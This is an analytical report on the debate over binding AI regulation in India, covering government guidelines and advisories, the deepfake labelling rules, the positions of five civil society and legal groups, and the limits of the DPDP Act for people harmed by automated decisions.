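# Indian civil society and legal think tanks on binding AI regulation

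## What rules does India have for AI, and who is asking for more?

India has no statute devoted to artificial intelligence (AI). Existing laws still apply to it: the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act), consumer and criminal law, and the rules of regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy, has also issued non-binding guidelines. It leaves much else to voluntary commitments, meaning promises by a company or industry body that no regulator or court can enforce as such. The alternative is binding rules, which are duties that a statute, statutory rules or a regulator imposes, with a legal consequence for breach.

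This report covers five organisations in the debate over whether the present arrangement is enough: IT for Change, the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), SFLC.in, Access Now and the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy. For most of the period, they were addressing a government that saw no need for an AI law. In October 2026 the IT minister said one was now warranted, which shifted the debate from whether to legislate to what the law should contain.

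### Industry guidelines and ministry advisories, 2023–2024

On 5 June 2023 NASSCOM, the trade association of India's IT and business process industry, issued guidelines on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. According to Frontline, an Indian news magazine, the guidelines covered anyone who researches, develops or uses such systems, whatever the size or location of their organisation. NASSCOM asked them to hold ethical reviews, give users information and control, reduce bias, validate their models, keep monitoring them after release and allow audits.

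NASSCOM's 2023 generative AI guidelines set out what it called "normative obligations", but companies that ignored them broke no law, and NASSCOM, as a trade association, could not fine anyone or take a product off the market. It did not intend the guidelines as an operating manual and hoped that more detailed standards would follow. Within days, MediaNama's *NASSCOM issues guidelines on research, development and use of Generative AI* (2023) asked how, "if at all", companies would put them into practice. The government had at that point decided against a dedicated AI law and planned to cover AI in a Digital India Act, which would succeed the IT Act. More than three years later, most AI services still fell under the IT Act.

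NASSCOM took the same position in a later document for engineers, *The Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India*, which it wrote with support from the law firm Anand and Anand. It called for "voluntary industry adherence" to responsible AI principles, partly to prepare for any future regulation.

MeitY's first attempt at a firmer approach lasted two weeks. On 1 March 2024, shortly before a general election and amid worry about deepfakes, the ministry sent online platforms an advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). Under its most striking clause, platforms were to offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users only with the government's explicit permission and a label warning that the output might be wrong. The ministry also told platforms to keep their systems from permitting bias or discrimination, to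 attach a permanent identifier to synthetic content that could be used as misinformation, and to report within 15 days on what they had done.

The advisory's scope was unclear. The minister of state, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on X that it applied to large platforms and not to startups, but its text contained no such limit and did not define words like "unreliable". MeitY replaced it on 15 March. According to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*, the second advisory dropped the requirements for government permission and status reports but kept the duty to label untested models as fallible.

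Neither advisory was a binding rule. Advisories do not have that status in Indian law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and the wording of the first one supports this. It threatened prosecution only for breaches of the IT Act and the rules under it, neither of which required anyone to get permission before releasing a model. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the quick withdrawal as a sign of agility. That reading is generous, because the ministry was withdrawing a licensing requirement that it had no evident power to impose and whose terms it had not defined.

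### The January 2025 report

In 2023 the government had already set up an advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser, and that group formed a subcommittee on governance. On 6 January 2025 MeitY published the subcommittee's draft, *Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (the January 2025 report), for public comment.

The subcommittee held that existing law already covered much of the harm people feared from AI, including deepfakes, and that the immediate task was to enforce it. It proposed an inter-ministerial group to coordinate policy, with a technical secretariat inside MeitY to map the AI industry and advise on risk. It advised against making either body a statutory authority yet, arguing that the government did not understand the AI ecosystem well enough to know what powers such an authority would need. The secretariat would therefore have had no power of its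 own to demand documents or impose penalties.

The subcommittee also proposed that the secretariat run a database of AI incidents so that officials could learn what was going wrong in India, not to find fault. Public bodies would report to it first, and private companies would be encouraged to join. The subcommittee also wanted the government to seek voluntary transparency commitments from industry. A company that built an AI system (a developer) or used one on people (a deployer) would thus have the same legal duties as before, but would be invited to disclose more.

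The ministry received more than 2,500 submissions, including some from the five groups. They came from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals. The official history of the exercise lists these types of sender but not how many wanted binding rules, so the total shows wide interest but not whether most submissions favoured such rules.

### The November 2025 Guidelines

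In July 2025 MeitY appointed a committee, chaired by IIT Madras professor Balaraman Ravindran, to review the comments and write the final text. The other ten listed members were officials, advisers and fellows of government bodies, a partner in a law firm and a co-founder of iSPIRT, a software industry think tank. None was listed as a representative of the five groups. The committee's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025; the "November 2025 Guidelines") came out on 5 November 2025.

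The committee based the document on seven principles, or *sutras*, adapted from a Reserve Bank committee's report on AI in finance. Under the one that drew attention, "Innovation over Restraint," responsible innovation should come before caution, other things being equal. Read strictly, the principle applies only when the arguments are otherwise balanced, not when a system is plainly dangerous. But the committee did not explain how to tell when other things are equal, and ministries will probably apply a principle with that name more broadly than its wording allows.

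The committee concluded that a separate AI law was not needed "at this stage", given "the current assessment of risks". It supported this with a table matching harms to statutes. Training a model on someone's personal data without consent falls under the DPDP Act, for example, and a misleading advertisement for an AI service falls under the Consumer Protection Act. For discrimination by AI hiring tools, the table lists four laws, which protect disabled people, transgender people and members of Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, or deal with wages. But India has no general statute against discrimination by private employers, and an applicant whom a hiring tool rejects because of her religion would find little in those four laws to rely on.

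The committee thought existing law had gaps. It wanted Parliament to amend the IT Act, whose category of "intermediary" covers everything from telecom companies to cyber cafes but fits badly with systems that generate content themselves. As another example, it said that AI that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus, which Indian law forbids because of sex-selective abortion, and it asked for a review of that law.

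For the rest, the committee relied on voluntary measures. It said their essential features include the "lack of legal enforceability or punitive action". To get companies to comply, it proposed incentives (access to regulatory sandboxes, government certification, technical help, and venture capital for firms that behave well) and pressure from competitors, civil society and parliamentary hearings. An annexure presents NASSCOM's playbook as a model of such measures. The committee also favoured a techno-legal approach, the government's term for using technical tools such as watermarks to help secure compliance with the law.

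The committee kept the incident database from the January 2025 report. Organisations would report their own failures in confidence and without threat of penalty, and the results would show policymakers what kinds of harm AI causes in India and how often. Yet the committee based its conclusion on the current assessment of risks, while recommending in the same document the database that would make such an assessment possible. It could argue that existing laws apply in the meantime, and that heavy duties imposed early could hold back a young industry for little gain. That argument depends on how well regulators enforce the existing laws, and the committee itself said that enforcement had to be timely and consistent.

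It also left open the possibility that some voluntary measures might become mandatory as the industry matured, with sectoral regulators enforcing them. The long-term part of its action plan included new laws for emerging risks. On 19 December 2025 the government repeated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that a single law across sectors was unnecessary at that stage.

### The turn in 2026

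In February 2026 the government was still promoting the November 2025 Guidelines at the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting that India hosted. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official explainer for the summit, conceded that voluntary frameworks are not legally enforceable and that it was unclear how liability should be divided among developers, deployers and users. It also pointed to one new piece of binding law, the 2026 amendments to the rules under the IT Act, which give platforms less time to take down unlawful AI-generated content. MeitY had therefore already accepted binding rules for deepfakes while resisting them for AI in general.

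The tone had changed by July, when S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, told a business channel that India needed "a well-calibrated set of rules", with safeguards "that AI platforms must follow". Krishnan had signed the foreword to the November 2025 Guidelines. In support of rules, he cited the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, which had begun to regulate access to certain frontier models, the most capable ones. IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) also records his warning that the framework would take some time.

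On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within 30 days. He said the paper would form the basis for regulation, but that AI "cannot be regulated by just having a law". Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) quotes him as adding that "a bulk of these regulations will have to be undertaken by the industry". IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) lists safety and deepfakes as the paper's main concerns. Vaishnaw also announced that the government would draw up a list of approved companies, and that only those could bid for AI projects in central and state government departments.

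Two weeks later, on 23 October, Vaishnaw went further, saying that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold and that it was time for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he did not explain what had prompted the change or describe any draft obligations.

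The two October statements are compatible, despite appearances, because the minister had committed himself to having a law but to almost nothing about its contents. A short statute requiring companies to adopt codes of practice and watermarks would satisfy both statements. So would a demanding statute enforced by a regulator, provided industry did most of the day-to-day compliance work.

On 6 December, nearly a month after the original deadline, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the consultation paper had been delayed. There was also no bill at that date, so the five groups' writing on AI regulation responds to the earlier policy, not to a draft law.

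### The data protection law

The DPDP Act, which Parliament passed in August 2023, is India's general law on digital personal data and the existing statute that officials cite most readily on AI. Its duties fall mainly on the data fiduciary, the Act's term for whoever decides why and how personal data are processed. A data fiduciary generally needs a person's consent, or another ground the Act allows, and must keep to the purpose it has stated. A Data Protection Board can investigate breaches and impose fines. The Act could not operate until the government issued rules, which it did in mid-November 2025, days after the November 2025 Guidelines. The main duties were set to begin 18 months after the rules were issued. Ravindran and colleagues counted the Act among the laws that make AI companies accountable, but left open some basic questions, such as whether limiting data use to a stated purpose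 is compatible with how modern AI systems work.

### The five groups

IT for Change is a non-profit organisation in Bengaluru that has worked on digital technology and social justice since 2000. It does research and international advocacy, and runs field projects with women and in schools in the state of Karnataka. It tends to treat AI as a matter of economic power as well as individual rights. Foundations and development agencies, including Canada's International Development Research Centre, fund its work.

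CIS, also a non-profit with roots in Bengaluru, was founded in 2008. Its researchers study privacy, access to knowledge, disability and internet governance, and much of its output is detailed comments on government drafts. The Kusuma Trust, a philanthropic foundation, was its main donor for years, and the Wikimedia Foundation has funded its work on Wikipedia in Indian languages.

SFLC.in is a legal services organisation in New Delhi that grew out of the free software movement and has been active since 2010. Its lawyers bring and support court cases on digital rights, advise people who need help, and keep a record of internet shutdowns across India. It relies on donations and grants.

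Access Now is the only international organisation among the five. It began in 2009 by helping Iranian protesters stay online, and now runs a digital security helpline, campaigns against internet shutdowns and organises RightsCon, a large conference on technology and human rights. Foundations, governments and companies fund it. It works on many countries, including India, and often applies a global standard to Indian proposals.

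The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a non-profit think tank in New Delhi, has the closest ties to the state. Since 2013 its lawyers have done research and drafting for ministries and other public bodies, including a study of facial recognition for NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. Vidhi's co-founder Arghya Sengupta sat on the expert committee that wrote a 2018 draft of the data protection law. Philanthropic grants support much of its independent research. Much of what Vidhi publishes carries an individual researcher's name, and staff of the other groups also write signed articles. A submission to MeitY in an organisation's own name is much better evidence of what the organisation wants than a signed article, which shows what its author thinks.

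## Do these groups think voluntary commitments are enough?

The most developed argument for voluntary commitments in India comes from outside the five groups. In a 2025 paper on what he calls AI self-regulation, Amlan Mohanty, a lawyer and research fellow at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, defends principles, commitments and technical standards that companies adopt by choice. A company that ignores them might damage its reputation or lose its membership in an industry body, but it would not be fined.

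Mohanty expects self-regulation to give companies predictability, because they would have a shared code of good practice and more confidence that the government will save binding rules for serious market failures. Officials could watch how companies behave under a voluntary code to see where the law has gaps before writing new rules. Regulators with few staff could leave routine matters to industry and spend their time on high-risk uses.

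The point about evidence matters most in India, where the government's advisers said in January 2025 that they did not know enough about AI to design a regulator. It is also the point most open to challenge, because if companies choose what to disclose, officials will learn much more about the careful companies than about the rest.

Mohanty concedes that self-regulation is unlikely to work unless the government rewards companies for joining, for example by making public contracts conditional on it. He also expects that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from AI will require binding rules. The contract condition is hard to reconcile with his own definition of self-regulation, which excludes compulsion, because a firm that sells mostly to ministries could hardly refuse to join.

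Mohanty reports that civil society groups were sceptical of self-regulation and thought it self-serving. Many of the experts among them saw some use for it, but only alongside binding rules. His evidence consists of policy literature and interviews with more than a dozen anonymous experts. The interviews show what people think of voluntary codes, not whether Indian companies keep them.

Mohanty also has interests in the matter, which he partly discloses. He used to run public policy for Google in India and consults for organisations that could benefit from his findings. Murali Krishnan (2025), in *India charts its own course on AI regulation*, names him as a lead author of the November 2025 Guidelines. Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the committee behind the Guidelines, commented on a draft of Mohanty's paper. His argument may still be right, but the paper and the Guidelines are not independent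 endorsements of it.

### IT for Change: a binding minimum for every system

IT for Change doubts that companies will volunteer for the commitments that matter. In its February 2025 *Submission to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology*, which responded to the January report, it argued that firms would commit selectively. They might do so because publishing a list of ethical principles costs almost nothing, whereas an outside audit may reveal problems that are expensive to fix. Some of what Mohanty heard is consistent with this view. Executives told him that they would take part only if the frameworks stayed purely voluntary and unenforceable.

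The group therefore asked for "baseline binding commitments" for all AI systems, including compulsory risk assessment and reporting of serious incidents. It also wanted a light burden of proof for people who complain of harm. Otherwise, someone denied a loan by an automated system might have to prove a fault in a model she cannot inspect.

For incident reporting, IT for Change borrowed from Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (roughly, its developer) to tell the authorities about a serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days from learning of the incident, but only ten after a death and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Failing to report is illegal under the Act, whereas the January 2025 report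 would only have encouraged private companies to report incidents. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so India would go further than the EU if it included the same duty in a baseline for all AI systems.

The group used Article 50(4) of the same Act as its model on deepfakes. A deployer that uses AI to create or alter images, audio or video so that they falsely appear authentic must disclose that the content is artificial. The duty is lighter for art and satire, with an exception for law enforcement. But the Act does not treat a person who uses AI for private, non-professional purposes as a deployer, so a direct copy of Article 50(4) would not cover a man who makes a fake nude of a former girlfriend, though it would cover an advertising agency or a political party.

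IT for Change also argued that India's offences of cheating and obscenity miss many deepfakes. Cheating requires that the person deceived hand over property, or do something that harms her or is likely to. Obscenity requires sexual content. A fake video of a trade union leader confessing to bribery might meet neither test, because it isn't sexual and the supporters who believe it may lose nothing themselves. The leader could sue for defamation, but only after the video had spread, whereas a duty to disclose would apply from publication.

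### SFLC.in and the labelling rule

MeitY did turn to binding rules for deepfakes, although it placed the main duties on platforms. On 22 October 2025 it published draft amendments to the rules under the IT Act. According to *Proposed Rules for AI Generated Content Amid Deepfake Concerns*, a summary by the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, services that let users make synthetic content would have to label it, with the label covering at least 10% of an image or the first 10% of an audio clip. Large social media companies would also have to ask users whether an upload was synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer.

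Internet companies told the ministry through their trade body that the draft amendments to the IT Rules were "unimplementable", as Aryan reported in *AI content norms unimplementable*. In its *Comments on the Draft Amendments to the IT Rules, 2021*, SFLC.in agreed with the ministry that deepfakes needed urgent regulation but called the draft impractical and overbroad. The definition of synthetic content covered anything a computer had helped to generate or modify, so a sharpened photograph or a summarised text might need a label. Platforms would lose their legal protection if they failed to act on unlabelled content, and SFLC.in expected them to respond by monitoring users more closely and removing too much.

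SFLC.in wanted rules aimed at particular harms. It preferred an advisory that the Election Commission sent to political parties two days after MeitY's draft. Parties could not use unlawful synthetic content that misrepresented a person's appearance or voice without consent, and had to remove such content within three hours of noticing it or receiving a report. They also had to keep records of who made their AI campaign material. The advisory is tidier than MeitY's draft, partly because the commission was dealing with a small set of known actors, which is easier than regulating every user of every image generator.

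IT for Change thought the draft did too little. Its *Submission on the Draft Amendments* (2025) argues that people who set out to deceive will not declare their uploads as fake, and that much of the damage comes from platforms' algorithms spreading harmful posts widely. The group wanted large platforms to slow the spread of harmful synthetic content, assess and audit their recommendation systems, publish figures such as how long they take to label or remove such content, and employ trained human moderators.

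It cited research in which labels did little to make content less persuasive, and in which people found unlabeled misinformation more believable when other items had labels. The second finding concerns labels that mark content as misinformation. The effect may be weaker for AI labels, which tell viewers how someone made a video but not whether it is true. Still, a voter who gets used to seeing labels on fakes could reasonably take a missing label as a sign that a video is real.

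MeitY's final rules, from February 2026, dropped the 10% minimum but still require prominent labels, and they exempt routine editing. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*, another law firm's guide, describes them as India's first binding duties specific to AI, in force from 20 February and applicable only to intermediaries. By July, the ministry had drafted further amendments to the same rules, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026).

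The two groups raised different legal concerns about that route. An intermediary under the IT Act handles other people's content and, if it takes due care, is not liable for it. SFLC.in argued that ChatGPT and similar services generate content themselves, so they are not intermediaries and the rules cannot cover them under the current Act. IT for Change worried that if the rules did cover them, a chatbot company could attach labels, claim an intermediary's protection and escape liability for what its system produced. SFLC.in's remedy is to amend the IT Act and IT for Change's is a separate AI law, both of which would need Parliament.

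SFLC.in's broader view of voluntary commitments is hard to establish. Its web page for *Recommendations on Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* has an introduction acknowledging the government's efforts, but no recommendations. Arjun Adrian D'Souza, a legal counsel there, wrote of MeitY's "balanced approach" to safety and innovation in an article that IAPP summarised, but he was describing government policy, which tells us little about what SFLC.in would make compulsory.

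### Access Now: working inside the voluntary scheme

Access Now was much gentler with the government than IT for Change was. In its March 2025 submission, *Feedback on the "AI Governance Guidelines Development Report"*, it strongly supported the subcommittee's principles and did not ask for an AI statute. It proposed additions, including channels for users and researchers to report errors and a requirement to assess AI's environmental impact. Three staff members signed the submission on Access Now's behalf, so it counts as an institutional position.

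The subcommittee had proposed voluntary commitments on disclosure, such as transparency reports and statements of what a system is for. Access Now's most important request was that these "be made mandatory and not optional for government actors as well". This could mean either that disclosure should be compulsory for both companies and the government, or that it should be compulsory only for the government.

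Only the words "as well" favour the first reading, that Access Now wants compulsory disclosure from companies in India. The narrower reading fits the whole document better. Access Now's stated reason is to keep the public sector accountable, and later in the submission it still calls the industry's promises voluntary commitments and only suggests ways to improve them.

It did want one firm duty for industry: groups that draft voluntary commitments should "be required to conduct inclusive consultations", because companies working alone would overlook risks that others know about. Companies could still refuse to sign the commitments, but industry could no longer write them by itself.

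Access Now was firmest that the government should avoid traceability, the ability to follow a piece of content back through the people who passed it on. The January 2025 report had mentioned it as a technical way to deal with deepfakes. On an end-to-end encrypted service such as WhatsApp, only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Access Now argued that to trace messages, the company would have to give each user a unique identifier and track chains of communication, which would mean rebuilding the service and giving up the privacy that people use it for. Instead, it suggested better in-app reporting tools and provenance records that let users check where a file came from.

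Since 2021, rules under the IT Act have required large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message when a court or the government orders it, and WhatsApp challenged that requirement in court. Access Now is therefore concerned that AI policy could give the government a new reason to demand the same thing. A digital rights group might also hesitate to call for binding rules in general, because some of the rules a government might write would leave users worse off.

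Access Now has taken a mild position in India, but not because it trusts self-regulation. It took part in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and afterwards called the law a failure for human rights and a victory for industry and law enforcement. IT for Change, by contrast, presents the same Act as an instructive example for India.

### CIS: checks before deployment

Shweta Mohandas, Amrita Sengupta and Anubha Sinha wrote CIS's response, *Comments and recommendations to the Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, which appeared on 6 March 2025. The page carries CIS's usual disclaimer that views belong to individual authors unless readers can reasonably infer otherwise. Readers can reasonably infer that these views are CIS's, because the text is presented as its submission to the government.

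CIS criticised the incident database most sharply because it would record harm only after somebody had suffered it. CIS wanted risk assessments before anyone deploys a system. It also doubted that public bodies, which were to report first, would always know what to report, since many buy AI systems from others and may not understand how the systems work. CIS wanted research institutions and civil society organisations to have access to the database, and suggested starting it with risks that researchers had already identified.

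Access Now likewise wanted public scrutiny of the database. The November 2025 committee chose confidential reporting without penalties, which may well bring in more candid reports. But outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has left something out, and neither group discusses that trade-off in its comments.

On voluntary commitments, Centre for Internet & Society researchers said that transparency needed to come with responsibility, and suggested audits in addition to the peer review that the subcommittee had mentioned. They wanted the government's approach to include rights and means of redress for the people on whom AI is used, as well as duties for companies. They did not say whether audits and risk assessments should be compulsory, or who would punish a company that skipped them. A company could therefore satisfy the audit proposal by hiring an auditor of its choice and not publishing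 the result.

The subcommittee wanted MeitY's technical secretariat to bring in experts from industry. CIS warned that this could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. It proposed capping the share of industry representatives, requiring experts to fully disclose their affiliations, and including civil society.

It did not ask for a general AI statute. It called the subcommittee's reasons for not yet creating a statutory regulator "valid considerations", and prioritised mapping the existing central and state rules and finding out whether existing regulators could apply them to AI. This is a sensible but slow first step, and it leaves open what should happen if someone deploys a harmful system while the mapping is under way.

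### Vidhi: two authors and no house view

Vidhi does not appear to have published its own position on voluntary commitments. Two articles by people connected with it suggest different answers, and both carry disclaimers that the views are not necessarily Vidhi's.

Ameen Jauhar led Vidhi's technology law team when he wrote *Charting a separate course*, apparently in 2022. He counted more than 160 ethical charters and similar frameworks for AI around the world and complained that they lacked "real, meaningful regulation and enforcement". He wanted India to develop its own approach and insisted that any future law cover the state as well as private companies. He did not say whether India should have one law for all AI, as the EU was then planning, or separate rules for particular uses, as he saw in the United States.

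The second author, Ted Perkin, interned at Vidhi in 2024 and was working for a member of Britain's House of Lords when *One Year on from Schufa and MEITY* came out in 2025. Perkin argued that AI does not necessarily need sweeping new legislation. Governments could handle much of AI regulation through non-binding guidance and existing law, as Singapore does, and might intervene only in high-risk industries or where existing law falls short.

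Perkin's two cautionary examples do little to support his argument. He criticises MeitY's March 2024 advisory as vague and burdensome, but it was, as a minister said at the time, only advice. He also finds too broad a 2023 judgment in which the EU's highest court held that Schufa, a German credit agency, was making automated decisions about people when lenders relied heavily on its scores. That judgment applied the EU's existing data protection law. Both measures therefore came from the kinds of instrument he recommends. His examples support careful drafting, which would improve a statute just as much.

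The two authors disagree less than they seem to, since Perkin accepts intervention for high-risk uses and Jauhar never asked for a single law covering everything. But Jauhar was a senior member of staff writing about the lack of enforcement, and Perkin was a former intern writing about the cost of compliance. Neither article is good evidence of what Vidhi would tell the government today.

### Reactions to the November 2025 Guidelines

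The most direct criticism of the Guidelines came from Amber Sinha, who formerly worked at CIS and now writes for Tech Policy Press. In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, published two weeks after their release, Sinha (2025) called them "conspicuously light on accountability and liability". The committee had blamed slow and unpredictable enforcement for many of the problems with existing law, but Sinha found that it offered little to improve this beyond telling regulators to be vigilant. He also noted that it was specific only about deepfakes, a politically sensitive subject. The article is a signed opinion piece and does not represent CIS.

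IT for Change used the same document more tactically. In its November 2025 submission on the labelling rule, it said that the Guidelines echoed its call for a law defining the duties and liabilities of developers, deployers and users. The committee had asked for legislative clarity on those roles, but it wanted to provide this by amending the IT Act and had concluded that a separate AI law was unnecessary for the time being. IT for Change was right about the gap in the law but overstated the Guidelines' support for its proposed remedy.

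The table sets out what each group would make compulsory, and for whom.

| Group | What it would make compulsory | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| IT for Change | Risk assessment, serious-incident reporting, technical documentation, independent audits, transparency and deepfake disclosure, under a separate AI law | Developers and deployers, with extra duties for large platforms |
| SFLC.in | Rules against specific harms from synthetic content; position on wider AI duties unclear | Those who create or distribute harmful synthetic content |
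| Access Now | AI disclosures; open consultation on voluntary commitments | Government bodies, and possibly companies, for disclosures; industry groups for consultation |
| CIS | Recommends audits, risk assessment before deployment and redress, without saying which should be compulsory; wants safeguards against capture | Developers and deployers; MeitY's secretariat for the safeguards |
| Vidhi | No institutional position; Jauhar wanted enforceable rules, Perkin intervention mainly for high-risk uses | The state and private companies (Jauhar); high-risk industries (Perkin) |

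## Is the data protection law enough, and what would data justice add?

As of December 2026, the DPDP Act offers almost nothing to people harmed by AI systems, because its provisions on individual rights do not take effect until May 2027. Even then, the Act will mostly govern the data used in a decision and will offer much less to someone who thinks the decision itself was wrong.

### What is in force in December 2026

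The government is bringing the Act into force in stages, on a timetable in the *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, 2025). The provisions creating the Data Protection Board took effect in November 2025. A year later, companies could register as consent managers, which let people give, review and withdraw consent for many services in one place. Consent notices, breach reporting and penalties start on 13 May 2027, according to *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026). Individual rights and most of the Board's powers also start then, according to *India's DPDP Act and Rules 2025*, a guide from the legal publisher Taxmann.

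In its *Initial Comments on the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), SFLC.in expected the Board's powers to begin in November 2026. Only the power to inquire into consent managers that break their registration conditions began then.

The Board also has nobody on it. MeitY advertised for a chairperson and four members in May 2026 but had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Consent managers are applying to the Board, but there is no one to approve them. Chaudhary pointed out in August, in *India's Data Protection Board* (2026), that courts had been referring litigants to it too.

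Until May 2027, people can claim compensation from a company under section 43A of the IT Act if its negligence with sensitive personal data causes them loss. The DPDP Act will then repeal that section without replacing it. The Board will be able to fine a company, but the money will go to the government.

### What the Act covers and what it leaves out

From May 2027, a data fiduciary asking for people's consent will have to tell them which data it wants and why. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (Ministry of Law and Justice, 2023) also contains a duty that bears directly on AI. If personal data are likely to be used to make a decision about someone, the data fiduciary must make sure the data are complete, accurate and consistent. The penalty for a company that breaks an ordinary duty under the Act is up to 500 million rupees, according to a Press Information Bureau explainer,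 which calls the Act and Rules "a strong and balanced system".

The law's accuracy duty covers data about the person, not the data used to train the model. A lender could hold a perfectly accurate record of an applicant but assess it with a model trained on borrowers very different from her. Centre for Internet & Society researchers found a similar problem in their study of AI in Indian healthcare, where respondents complained about the quality of Indian datasets and some developers relied on data from richer countries.

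The Act does not apply to personal data that someone has made public herself, or that another person has published because a law required it. A developer can therefore collect a blogger's posts about her own life and train a model on them without asking her. The Act still covers other personal data found online, such as a leaked medical file, but a developer whose software copies millions of web pages cannot easily determine who published what, or why. The Act also does not specify what happens if the blogger later deletes her posts.

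The exemptions for the state are wider. The central government can exempt an agency completely on grounds such as security or public order. Welfare departments can decide on benefits using data from official databases that the government has approved for the purpose, without fresh consent. No state body has to erase data when a person asks or when the original purpose has ended. State bodies must still correct data that they use for decisions about people, but the right to correction covers only data that a person agreed to share or volunteered, so it may not cover someone whose details a department took from another database.

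Access Now's *Submission on the draft Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* asked the government to remove the exemption from erasure. MeitY could not have done that in the Rules, because the exemption is in the Act, which only Parliament can amend. The submission also proposed quarterly public reports on whose data departments had used for benefits and how they had handled requests. MeitY could have adopted this proposal, but the final Rules do not include it.

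Access Now also complained that the draft told departments to take "reasonable security safeguards" without specifying them. The final wording is no clearer. This probably does limited harm, because the Rules set minimum security measures for every data fiduciary, which under the Act includes the state. Some of these measures are precise, such as keeping access logs for a year, but others are open to interpretation. SFLC.in noticed that MeitY had changed "includes" to "such as" before a list of techniques like encryption, which makes it easier for a company to say it chose another.

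Access Now wanted the security rules to take effect immediately, citing a breach at Star Health Insurance that exposed the data of 31 million people. Companies had lobbied for a compliance period of 18 to 24 months, and MeitY gave them 18. Many could probably have complied sooner. In the Centre for Internet & Society survey, 77% of healthcare institutions and 64% of technology companies said they already audited or evaluated their privacy and security measures, although organisations tend to overstate their good practices in surveys.

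Better security would not help a person who lost a job or a loan because of a bad prediction. She would need a right to contest the decision, which the Act does not contain. The closest provision is a rule requiring "significant" data fiduciaries, which the government selects by criteria such as the volume and sensitivity of their data, to check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. Access Now asked MeitY to name automated decision-making in that rule, ban software that endangers rights, and make companies publish their full impact assessments. MeitY did none of this, and the final rule covers software for operations such as hosting, displaying, modifying or sharing data, which fits a social media platform better than a credit-scoring company.

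The government replies that other laws fill such gaps, and it also reads the DPDP Act broadly. Bahukhandi (2026), in *AI Regulation In India*, quotes the November 2025 Guidelines as saying that the Board can "investigate harms caused by misuse of AI-driven profiling". That reading is generous, because the Act does not mention profiling, so the Board could act only if the company had also broken one of its duties about data. The Board could not fill the gap itself either, because it has no power to issue guidance or regulations (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of India, Explained*).

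### A refused loan

Suppose that in June 2027 a woman applies for a loan through an app. A scoring company rates her automatically, and the lender turns her down within a minute. Under the DPDP Act she could take these steps:

1. She can ask the lender for a summary of the data it is processing about her, what it is doing with them, and which companies it has shared them with. She cannot demand the reasons for the refusal or an explanation of the score. If the government has exempted the lender as a startup, she cannot demand the summary either.
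2. If the summary shows an old loan as unpaid when she in fact repaid it, she can make the lender correct the record. The lender does not have to score her again.
3. She can try the scoring company, but her rights to a summary and to correction apply only to organisations to which she gave consent or volunteered her data. If the company obtained her data on another legal basis, she may get nothing from it.
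4. If the lender ignores her, she must first use its complaints process, which can take up to 90 days. She can then go to the Board, which has six months to finish an inquiry and can extend that by three months at a time. If her data were accurate and the lender had a legal basis for using them, it has broken no duty, however odd the score.

The government's reply has some force here, because other laws would help her. The Reserve Bank has long told banks to give rejected loan applicants the main reasons in writing, and credit information law lets people see and correct their credit reports. These protections exist because lending has an old and fairly attentive regulator, and a woman rejected by a hiring algorithm has no comparable protection.

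In the European Union (EU) she could rely on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Schufa case concerned a woman in much the same position. A bank refused her credit after Schufa gave her a poor score, and Schufa would not show her how it had calculated the score. Schufa said that the bank, not Schufa, had made the decision, but the bank might not have known how the score was calculated. The court closed this gap by treating a score as a decision in itself when the lender relies on it heavily.

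The court then interpreted EU law for a German court, which still had to decide the woman's claim. Perkin is not strictly right that it instructed Schufa to give consumers certain rights, but he describes those rights correctly. The applicant can ask for a person to intervene, put her side of the case and contest the result. The data protection commissioner in Hamburg added that the reviewer needs enough expertise and time to question the machine's answer. In February 2025 the EU court also held that a credit agency owed a customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither the Indian nor the European applicant has a right to the loan, but both can correct a wrong fact, and the European can also argue that correct facts led to a bad decision.

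Perkin finds this rule too blunt. It puts automated decisions from many sectors into one legal category, and it spreads liability between the agency and the lender, so both may pay for compliance without knowing which of them would be liable for a mistake. The objection to grouping sectors together is not very persuasive, because Article 22 already excludes trivial decisions such as film recommendations, though it can cover a refused loan or job application.

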